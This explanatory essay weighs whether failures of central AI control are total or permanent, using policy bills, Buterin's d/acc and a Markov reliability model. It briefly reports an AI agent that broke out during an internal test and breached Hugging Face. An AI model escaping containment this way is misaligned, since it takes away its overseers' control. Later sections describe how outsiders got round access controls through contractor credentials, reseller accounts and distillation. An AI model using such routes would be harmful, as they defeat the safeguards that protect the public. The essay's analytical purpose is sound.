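# Whether the failure of central control over AI is total and irreversible

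## What central control of AI means and why its failure is said to be total

Central control of AI is an arrangement in which one body, or a few acting together, decides who may build, hold or use dangerous AI capabilities. A national laboratory, a licensing office or a treaty organization could run one. Supporters reason that a very capable AI system might help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer networks, or might itself act against people. They think it is easier to keep such a system in few hands than to defend against everyone who has one. The main alternative, distributed defense, has no single gatekeeper and relies on many independent defenders and widely available defensive tools. One argument for it is that a central regime, once robbed, captured or abused, fails everywhere at once and for good.

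### Weights, hosted access and open-weight models

A trained AI model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's permission and possibly without its knowledge.

Most users of the leading commercial models have only hosted access, which means that the owner keeps the weights and runs the model on its own machines, and users send it requests over the internet. The owner can log requests, refuse some of them, or close an account. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model in private and retrain it to do things the developer tried to prevent. The developer can take down the download page, but it has no control over the copies people have already downloaded.

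### The main forms of central control

The most concentrated form of central control is a single national or international project that does all of the most advanced AI work while everyone else stays below some limit. No state or group of states has such a monopoly today. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) discusses a proposal for one called MAGIC, a "multinational AGI consortium", and notes that it could grow into a minimal world government if it succeeded. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a national version in which the United States gains a decisive lead and then presses China into a treaty limiting its AI hardware.

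Licensing leaves development with private firms but makes them get permission. American developers do not need a general federal license to train or release a model, but some proposals in Congress come close. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also worked on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

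Vetted access applies the same idea to hosted models. The owner checks who a customer is before allowing use of the more dangerous functions. Since 2025, for example, OpenAI has asked organizations to verify their identity before using some of its models through its API. A company that does this controls access only to its own products.

Export controls work further upstream, by restricting sales of chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but some may have reached China anyway. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. Lawmakers responded by pushing for stricter controls in the year-end defense bill, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For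 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), also thought Congress might act on chip exports before the session ended. If the allegations are true, one buyer got around a rule that continued to constrain others, and lawmakers then tried to tighten it.

Limits on computing power target the same bottleneck, within one country or worldwide. A regime could cap the size of training runs, register large collections of chips, or build chips that stop working without authorization. American bills so far mostly use computing power as a threshold for which developers have duties. Such thresholds become outdated quickly. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) gives the example of SB-1047, a failed 2024 California bill that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train; the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was soon trained for about $6 million and was comparable to the best models of its time.

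### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, combines several of these forms. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review.

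The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to license the outside assessors, but not developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could still suspend or restrict a company's AI development on grounds of "imminent catastrophic risk." Suspension has a precedent, since an order halted Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026.

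The bill also includes safeguards against misuse of that authority. According to the summary from Trahan's office (2026), a developer under an order can seek an expedited hearing, where the secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. The federal district court in Washington can then review the order, and its decision can be appealed to the D.C. Circuit. Congress receives every order and a twice-yearly report on the use of the power. A developer that violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations are crimes.

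According to the same summary, however, this section would be the only means by which any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. The bill as introduced would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If a firm captured the Commerce Department and the department stopped issuing orders, no other federal agency could step in on those grounds, and the states would have little room to compensate. The dispute over federal and state powers therefore bears directly on how much protection would be lost if a single office were captured.

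On November 19 Trahan released a revised outline that turns this clause into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that the full revised text was still not public. The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

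A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only systems available to outside users, and only incidents outside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the agent broke out during an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill would therefore probably not cover the breach that prompted it, which suggests that central control can have gaps even before anyone attacks it.

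### Buterin's case for distributed defense

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, wrote his 2023 essay partly in reaction to plans to give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best. His alternative is "d/acc," where the d stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and "differential," meaning that society should speed up some technologies more than others. The core idea, according to the follow-up, *d/acc*, is to build technologies that shift the balance between attack and defense toward defense, without giving more power to central authorities.

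He sorts the work into four fields. Physical defense includes infrastructure that keeps running when supply chains break. Biological defense covers air filtering, early epidemic detection, and vaccines that many facilities can make from open instructions. Cyber defense means hardened operating systems, secure chips and cryptography. His favorite example of what he calls information defense is Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that shows readers corrections that users with differing political views have rated helpful.

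An imagined pandemic in 2042 shows how the parts are meant to work together. Air filters have already slowed transmission. Pocket testers receive an update for the new virus within a day of its sequencing, and people who test positive stay home. The outbreak dies out even though only about 60 percent of people follow the protocol. The scenario isn't evidence that such a defense is feasible, but it shows the appeal of one that doesn't need everyone to cooperate.

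As evidence against central control, he writes that research funded by major governments may have caused Covid and that the World Health Organization did not acknowledge for years that the disease was airborne. He also cites the attempt by OpenAI's board in 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, for reasons the directors would not explain. These are reasonable examples of central control failing, but poor evidence that such failures are permanent. The WHO did acknowledge its error, though it took years, and OpenAI's employees forced the board to back down by threatening to quit.

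Buterin also ran polls on social media asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by a decade or monopolized by one group with a ten-year head start. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, whichever company, government or international body was the proposed monopolist. The polls were small and his respondents are not representative of the public, but the results suggest that distrust of a monopolist does not depend much on who it is.

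The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, summarized Buterin's 2023 essay in its newsletter *Defensive Accelerationism* as a call to build defensive technology rather than give governments control of AI. That was fair at the time, but by 2025, pressed by critics who expected very powerful AI within a few years, Buterin had accepted that defensive technology might need time to catch up. He favored legal liability first. If that proved too weak, he would support a global "pause button" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, to keep running. The same signatures would authorize every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt an army or a favored company. He calls this a stopgap, because in five years a laptop may well do what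 takes a supercomputer now.

He also doubts that a balance among many powerful AIs would last without deliberate effort. Ethereum's developers have worked for years to stop any one program from dominating their network, and *My techno-optimism* credits that deliberate effort, not market forces, with reducing the leading program's share from above 70 percent to below 45. He fears that if AIs can improve themselves, the strongest might get far ahead of the others before anyone could react.

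### The argument in numbered premises

The case against central control, in its strongest form, runs as follows.

1. A central control regime can fail by theft, capture or abuse.
2. Such a failure removes all of the regime's protection at once.
3. The failure cannot be undone.
4. Many weaker, independent defenses are therefore safer, even if they fail more often.

Theft here mostly means copying the weights. Capture means the regime's powers come to serve a firm, faction or ruler while its formal purpose stays the same. Abuse means the rightful holders use those powers for ends or to a degree that their mandate does not justify.

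Buterin holds premise 1, writing that "the center is often itself the source of risk." He worries mainly about capture, abuse and error at the top, and much less about stolen weights. The 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, accepts a narrower version of the premise, that badly designed controls on computing power can threaten privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power. The paper still favors governing AI through computing power, and proposes to limit these risks through narrower scope, procedural safeguards and periodic review. Those remedies make sense only if a regime can go partly wrong and then recover.

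Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who founded SingularityNET, a decentralized marketplace for AI services, has long argued that no single company or government should control advanced AI and that open, decentralized networks should develop it. He therefore supports premise 1 and the conclusion. His worry about who controls AI would still apply even if most failures were limited and reversible.

Buterin makes the clearest case that the failure would be permanent, though he hedges. Past tyrannies had limits because rulers could not watch everyone and needed other people to carry out their orders. If AI does the watching and robots do the fighting, he writes, a totalitarian regime "may well" stay "locked in" forever. He adds that licensing schemes, even if they lower the risk of extinction, could raise the chance of "some kind of permanent lock-in to centralized totalitarianism." Both statements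 concern political capture, and neither implies that a stolen model ends all protection.

Outright defenders of Premise 2 are the hardest to find. Buterin comes closest when he warns that under such a regime there may be "no place to hide," but he is describing the reach of a ruler's power, not the loss of every safeguard against everyone else. He also says that "centralized control is a spectrum," which fits badly with the idea that it can fail in only one way. The premise seems to enter the argument mostly as an unstated assumption that central control is a single barrier with a single point of failure.

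### Why total loss and permanence are separate claims

A failure of control can be total, in that it reaches everywhere, and still be repairable. Buterin's pause button could fail this way. One set of signatures serves every chip, so a thief who obtained the signing keys of all three bodies could authorize every machine in the world. The ability to pause them would be lost everywhere within a week. But if the chips accepted replacement keys, the three bodies could cancel the stolen ones and restore it.

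If someone leaks the weights of one dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies, so that part of the loss is permanent. The regime may still guard newer and more capable models, and its chip controls may still limit how many copies a thief can run. An outsider who uses a stolen account to get into a hosted model does less damage, provided the owner notices and closes the account.

The argument requires failure to be both total and permanent. If failures are total but short, the harm depends on what attackers do before control is restored. That harm could be terrible, since restoring control would not undo any deaths, but it can be weighed against the frequent failures of weaker defenses. If failures are permanent but partial, losses accumulate. Enough leaked models could eventually leave a regime with nothing worth guarding, but defenders could prepare between leaks, which a sudden collapse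 would not allow.

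## How to measure the extent and permanence of a failure

Computer security teams already rate the damage from a breach separately from the difficulty of repairing it. Under US-CERT's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023), an American federal agency that finds an intruder separately rates the effect on its services, the information involved and recoverability. The recoverability scale runs from "regular," meaning that the agency can predict the repair time with the resources it has, to "not recoverable." The example given for "not recoverable" is sensitive data that someone has copied and posted publicly, which can happen without any interruption to the agency's services.

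According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that developers listing a model's risks have to consider separately whether a risk could materialize too fast for mitigation and whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

American officials eventually merge their ratings into one score between 0 and 100, which the OSCE, a European security organization, describes as a weighted average of eight categories. A single score helps a response team decide which incident to handle first. It is little use for testing the argument against central control, because a brief failure everywhere and a small permanent one could get the same score.

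### The share of protection lost

A control regime protects people by lowering the harm they can expect from dangerous AI. Let N be the expected yearly harm with no regime, W the harm while the regime works, and F the harm during a failure. The share of protection lost is

s = (F − W) / (N − W).

An s of 0 means the failure makes no difference, and an s of 1 means people are as exposed as if the regime had never existed, which is what "total" means in premise 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expected harm is 100 units a year without a regime, 20 with one, and 40 after a thief copies one model. The failure has removed 20 of the 80 units of protection, so s is 25 percent. The other 75 percent remains because the regime still stops most actors in most places.

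The share can also exceed 1, which means the failure is worse than a total loss of protection. A captured regime might turn its monitoring and its monopoly on powerful models against the public, and do harm that nobody could have done without the regime. Buterin fears this kind of failure, with a ruler from whom there is "no place to hide".

Nobody can observe N directly, since it describes a world that did not happen. Any value of s is therefore a judgment. Asking for a value is still useful, because anyone who calls a failure total then has to say which actors it frees from control, and where.

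### Detection, containment and recovery

The time to detection runs from the start of a failure until someone who can act on it notices. The time to containment runs from detection until the effects stop spreading. Recovery comes when the lost protection returns, which may happen years after containment or never.

Multiplying s by the length of a failure gives a rough measure of its total harm. A regime that loses a quarter of its protection for eight months scores the same as one that loses all of it for two. The two failures are equivalent only if harm accrues evenly. For example, an attacker who needs a single afternoon to release a pathogen would much prefer the short, total failure.

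Late detection can also turn a repairable fault into an unrepairable one. If a backup fails silently, nobody knows until the main system fails too, and by then there may be nothing left to restore from. Engineers therefore usually count the time a fault goes undetected as part of the repair time. Official reporting periods tend to start later. US-CERT gives agencies one hour to report an incident after their security staff identify it, however long the intruder has been inside.

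The yearly chance of recovery is the probability that a failure still under way at the start of a year ends during that year. If recoveries arrive at a constant rate ρ, this chance is 1 − exp(−ρ). At a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance is 18 percent and the average failure lasts five years.

### Three things that may or may not be reversible

A leak cannot be undone, but the value of the leaked information to the thief can change. Replacing a stolen password makes the old one worthless. Stolen model weights cannot be invalidated this way, so the danger from a copied model shrinks only as defenders fix the weaknesses it can exploit or as other protections improve.

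The harm that someone does with the information can be permanent even if the regime recovers quickly. Deaths are irreversible, though victims can rebuild computers and sometimes recover money.

The power to correct the regime is the ability to dismiss its officials, overturn their orders and rewrite its rules. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat this power as permanently lost only if humanity loses both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. They argue that delegating decisions to AI does not meet this standard by itself, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

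These losses can occur separately. When a model's weights become public, courts and elections stay as they were. A captured regime may also keep its models fully secure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could strike down an abusive suspension order and restore the limits on the commerce secretary's power, but the developer would not get back the months it lost.

The power to correct failures matters most in assessing whether a regime's failure is permanent. It lets a society respond to a leak with new controls or better defenses. Without it, the society may be unable to use any of the remedies still formally available.

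### A model with three states

Engineers generally use models from the Markov family to analyze systems that can fail and be repaired, according to *Reliability and Availability of Repairable Systems*, a textbook chapter. MathPages' *Markov Modeling for Reliability* describes a Markov model as a list of a system's possible states, the paths between them, and a rate for each path. Its simplest example is a single component that is either healthy or failed.

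A model of a control regime needs three states, which are working, failed but recoverable, and permanently failed. It also needs a threshold for failure, such as the loss of more than half the regime's protection, so that a small loss does not count. While the regime works, failures occur at a rate of λ a year, and a share q of them are permanent. The regime therefore moves from working to permanent failure at rate λq and to recoverable failure at rate λ(1 − q). It returns from recoverable failure to working at rate ρ. Permanent failure is what *Markov Analysis*, a reliability course text, calls an absorbing state, meaning that the regime cannot leave it.

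Consider first a regime whose failures are all recoverable, so that q is 0. In the long run it must enter failure as often as it leaves. If p is the share of time it spends failed, entries occur at rate λ(1 − p) and exits at rate ρp. Setting these equal gives

p = λ/(λ + ρ).

With the invented values λ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.2, the regime on average fails once per 50 years of working time and takes five years to recover. It therefore spends 0.02/0.22, or about 9 percent, of its time failed. Losing most of its protection for about four and a half years in every fifty could be disastrous, even though every failure ends.

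The result depends on how fast repair is relative to failure. *Markov Analysis* gives the example of a workshop with three machines and one repairman, where the repair rate is a hundred times each machine's failure rate. All three machines are running at once 97 percent of the time. A system of AI control that relies on courts and legislatures to make repairs is unlikely to achieve so high a ratio.

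*Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) applies the same mathematics to whole societies. It models 50 global risks, from fiscal crises to cyberattacks, as switching on and off at random. The model uses likelihood estimates from more than 1,000 experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum and is fitted to events between 2000 and 2012. If the risks did not affect one another, each would, in the long run, be active for the share of time given by the formula above.

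### What permanent failures add

Once q is above 0, the regime has a chance of failing for good in every year that it works. The probability that this happens within T years is about

1 − exp(−λqT).

Because the rate is constant, the chance of avoiding a permanent failure in any short interval is 1 minus λq times the interval's length, and multiplying these chances over T years gives the formula exp(−λqT). The table uses the same invented failure rate of 0.02 a year.

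| Share of failures that are permanent (q) | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 200 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 9.5% | 33% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 9.5% |

The figures for q below 1 are too high, by about three percentage points at most, because the formula leaves out the time a regime spends in recoverable failure. In this model, no new failure can begin during that time. For q = 0.1 over 50 years, the exact answer is 8.8 percent.

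Two people could agree completely about how often regimes fail but disagree about q, the probability that a failure of central control is permanent. On these numbers, someone who sets q to 1 should think the regime will more likely than not be gone within 50 years, while someone who sets q to 0.01 should put the chance at 1 percent.

The difference between recoverable and permanent failure matters more the longer the regime has to last. This is because the share of time spent in recoverable failure settles near 9 percent after a decade or two, while the chance of having failed permanently keeps rising toward 100 percent, however small q is. The average wait for a permanent failure is 50 years if q is 1, about 545 years if q is 0.1, and about 5,500 years if q is 0.01.

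Doubling the repair rate ρ to 0.4 would cut the time spent in recoverable failure from 9 to 5 percent, but it would leave the chance of permanent failure almost unchanged. Preventing failures does reduce that chance, because it depends on the product of the failure rate λ and the probability q that a failure is permanent. To match the effect of lowering q from 1 to 0.01, though, a regime would have to fail only once in 5,000 years instead of once in 50.

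*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2023), shows how severe this accumulation becomes. If each century carries the same risk r of extinction, the risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. The risk per century would have to be around one or two in a million for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad also warns against judging present policy by such totals, because people alive now can change the risk in their own century far more than in distant ones. The same caution applies to the right-hand columns of the table, because no government can fix q for the next 500 years.

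Designers can also start with a tolerable level of risk and calculate how reliable recovery must be. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space settlements, assumes a dangerous event once a decade and a tolerable harm rate of one in 10,000 a year, so crews could fail to restore the system after at most one such event in a thousand. The study treats this figure as a requirement, not as measured performance. For a control regime with λ = 0.02, keeping the chance of permanent failure over 50 years to 1 percent requires q to be no more than 0.01.

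A regime can become safer even as its q rises. Suppose a regime suffers 20 failures in a thousand years, two of them permanent. A new safeguard then prevents twelve of the recoverable failures and one of the permanent ones. Seven failures remain, one of them permanent, so q has risen from 10 to 14 percent although the regime now fails permanently half as often. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about catastrophes in general, that a measure that stops mostly recoverable ones makes those that remain look worse. Comparisons between regimes should therefore use λq, the yearly rate of permanent failure.

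In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough to survive it. In the terms used here, prevention lowers λ, response limits s and the time to containment, and resilience lowers q, so their conclusion is a reason not to spend money only on lowering q.

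### Limits of the model

The rates will not stay constant as AI improves. Better models could raise λ by helping thieves, or they could help defenders detect thieves sooner. They could also raise q if they made lock-in easier, meaning that society stays in one state for a very long time because nobody is able or willing to change it. An estimate based on today's q could therefore be much too high or much too low. When the rates change, the sum of each year's λq replaces the product λqT. If q started at 0.01 and doubled every decade, the chance of permanent failure over 50 years would be about 6 percent, compared with 1 percent if q stayed at 0.01.

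A constant recovery rate also means that a failure in its twentieth year is as likely to end as one in its first. Real regimes may differ, since a new ruler could become harder to remove as loyalists fill the courts, or easier as the ruler ages and loses allies.

Failures can also cause one another. Szymanski and colleagues compare the risks they study to houses in a city, which can catch fire on their own or from a neighboring house. Their model fitted the historical record significantly better when it allowed one risk to trigger another. In a control regime, a theft might frighten a government into claiming emergency powers, which would raise the chance of abuse.

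Some permanent losses have no starting date. Sienicki and Sienicki include a separate term in their accounting for outcomes that occur without a catastrophe, such as a gradual transfer of authority that people can no longer reverse. Similarly, a firm's capture of a regulator over fifteen years of lobbying and hiring does not fit a model that treats failures as separate events.

Outside observers cannot easily tell whether a failure is permanent or merely long. On the invented numbers, with q = 0.1, a failure still unrepaired after ten years is slightly more likely to be recoverable than permanent. If it is still unrepaired after twenty years, the chance that it is permanent is about 86 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist that a lack of recovery by some date does not prove irreversibility, and that anyone who claims permanence must explain what blocks every realistic way to recover.

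The historical record contains only failures that somebody noticed. US-CERT's reports begin when an agency identifies an incident, so undetected intruders are never counted. Szymanski and colleagues compiled their history from news, academic articles, websites and Wikipedia, which also omit failures that nobody noticed. Known cases therefore tend to understate how often regimes fail and how long failures go undetected.

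They may understate q as well, since people can repair only what they have found. Suppose that 100 thefts occur and 20 do permanent damage, for instance because a foreign state secretly keeps and uses what it took. If investigators discover 64 of the 80 recoverable thefts but only five of the permanent ones, the record will contain five permanent cases out of 69, and an analyst would estimate q at 7 percent instead of 20 percent. Secrecy can also make q look too high, because a company that contains a breach within an hour may never mention it, while a disaster that nobody can repair is hard to hide. The estimate is probably too low for theft, where a successful thief stays hidden, but the direction of the bias is harder to judge for political capture.

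Even a complete record would leave q uncertain because there are few cases. If 5 percent of failures were permanent, there would still be about a one in five chance that 30 failures would all end in recovery.

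## When outsiders gain access to a model that its owner still hosts

In the mildest form of theft, the weights stay on the owner's servers. Outsiders get hold of a password or an access key, or open an account under a false name, and send the model requests as a customer would. They can use it only until the owner cuts them off.

### What intruders get and what the owner can see

Intruders with hosted access can ask the model for code, analysis or plans and save the answers. They can't copy or retrain the model, and the owner's filters and usage limits still apply.

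The owner's logs usually record the account, time, network address and payment details for each request, which can be enough to identify the people involved. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it traced one group of fraudulent accounts to specific researchers at a Chinese developer.

Logs are less useful when intruders use a real user's credentials, because their requests are then recorded under the name of someone the owner trusts. Some business customers also don't want the owner to keep their data. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system for such customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. The system might catch an attack in progress, but investigators would presumably have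 few records to examine afterwards.

The owner can end an intrusion by canceling the credentials or closing the account the intruders are using. If it doesn't know which accounts those are, it can reset everyone's credentials or shut the model off. None of these steps deletes the answers that intruders have already saved.

### The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it let about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, use the model to secure their own systems first. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing, including some in every major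 operating system and web browser.

A handful of people in a private group on the chat platform Discord gained access that same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, on April 21, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used that member's credentials, and details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, helped it work out where to find the model. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

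Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, and that it had no indication the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the intrusion from journalists, although the company did not say so. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Both this claim and Anthropic's statement could be true if the contractor had those models in the same environment.

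The group still had access when Bloomberg published, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The intrusion therefore lasted at least two weeks. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly when the access ended or how it confirmed that it had ended.

On the available evidence, the public lost very little protection. The group reportedly used the model, one of the world's most capable hacking tools, to build simple websites. According to SiliconANGLE, it avoided offensive tasks to evade detection. If so, Anthropic's monitoring deterred the group from requesting attacks, even though it failed to detect the intrusion. People planning a single serious attack might have accepted the risk of detection.

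If the group had looked for software flaws, it could have kept its findings after losing access. But those findings would have become less useful as developers fixed the flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities. An intruder who had saved the same 271 could then have used them only against people who had not updated.

Other intruders may have been more dangerous. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He reasoned that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each added person made a leak more likely. His argument is plausible, but he offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) makes the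 weaker claim that nobody can rule out that other groups have already extracted dangerous knowledge. This case came to light because someone who knew about it talked to a reporter and the group was willing to show off its access, whereas an intelligence service would have kept quiet.

The weak point was a contractor. An owner that shares its models with vetted outsiders depends on each outsider's security, and it may see less of what happens on their systems than on its own.

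### Shutting off a hosted model

Two months later, Anthropic disabled two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the U.S. government had told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order was unrelated to the Discord group, but an owner could also cut off all access in response to a serious breach.

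Revocation can also be selective. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the networking company Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it.

The shutdown hurt legitimate users. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly establish each user's nationality. An owner that cannot tell intruders from customers must likewise either let some intruders stay or shut everyone out.

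Closing accounts one at a time is less disruptive, but people who lose an account can often get another. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, yet Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a large, open trade there. Resellers known as "transfer stations" pass their customers' requests to Claude through accounts registered abroad, sometimes for as little as 10 percent of the official price. Anthropic has added phone, card and live biometric checks, and the resellers have found ways around each. Some have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*.

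Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and says that such networks replace accounts as it bans them. Each ban shuts down an account but does little to reduce the total traffic. This evidence applies less to tightly restricted models. Anyone in a supported country can buy ordinary access to Claude, so Anthropic has to find fraudulent customers among a huge number of real ones. With 50 approved organizations, it could check each by hand, although their employees and contractors would still be a risk.

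### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts that exercise some skill, such as writing software, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work or invent practice tasks for it. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The leading American companies forbid customers to distill their most advanced models without permission.

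The owner can't undo distillation by closing accounts, because the rival already has the answers and has trained its own model on them. If the rival then publishes that model's weights, as Chinese developers often do, anyone can download a model with the same skills. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Refusals give some protection here, since a rival can't train on answers that the stronger model never gave. But they don't protect general skills. The campaigns that Anthropic describes mostly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Claude routinely demonstrates these skills for ordinary customers, and they are also useful to an attacker.

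On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Qian, the White House warned in an April 23 memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese entities using tens of thousands of accounts.

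By then an even larger campaign had begun. Avcioglu (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*, reports that Anthropic wrote to two U.S. senators on June 10, accusing operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab of holding 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic had said in February that it was strengthening its detection and account checks. Those measures may have helped it find the new campaign, but they evidently did not prevent it.

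Detecting a campaign early doesn't necessarily stop it either. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping cheaper rivals. Outsiders can't check the counts without the logs. Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. TechInformed reported that none of the three developers accused in February had responded publicly by the time it published. Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Alibaba had no comment.

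Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House both wrongly treat the proxy accounts as a system that a few Chinese labs designed for extraction. She says the accounts belong to a much larger market that also serves students, professors and hobbyists. Anthropic itself says that one network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A fraudulent account is therefore not proof of distillation, and it is hard to know how many of the 24,000 accounts were used mainly for distillation.

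The resellers could also supply training data, since every prompt and answer passes through their servers. If they sell records of these exchanges, a developer could distill Claude without opening an account that Anthropic could ban. Chinese programmers have claimed that some resellers keep such records, but IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* notes that systematic collection and sale remain unconfirmed.

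### How much the rivals gained

Anthropic says that the rapid progress of the accused labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In July, after Moonshot released a strong model called Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios both described distillation as stealing. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, which favors tough action against Chinese developers, concedes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity.

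The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much Claude's answers improved another developer's model, because one exchange can be a short question or a long programming task. A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with the answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the accused developers could do that, and they have little reason to publish what they find.

DeepSeek's chip shortage is better evidence that distillation does not remove the need for computing power. In remarks to investors that leaked in July, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He called the shortage "basically unsolvable" for now. If Anthropic's accusation is right, DeepSeek got around the ban on using Claude in China and was still short of chips. Moonshot may have got around both the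 ban and the chip shortage. Kratsios said it had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. Even so, according to Transformer, the model was behind the best American ones.

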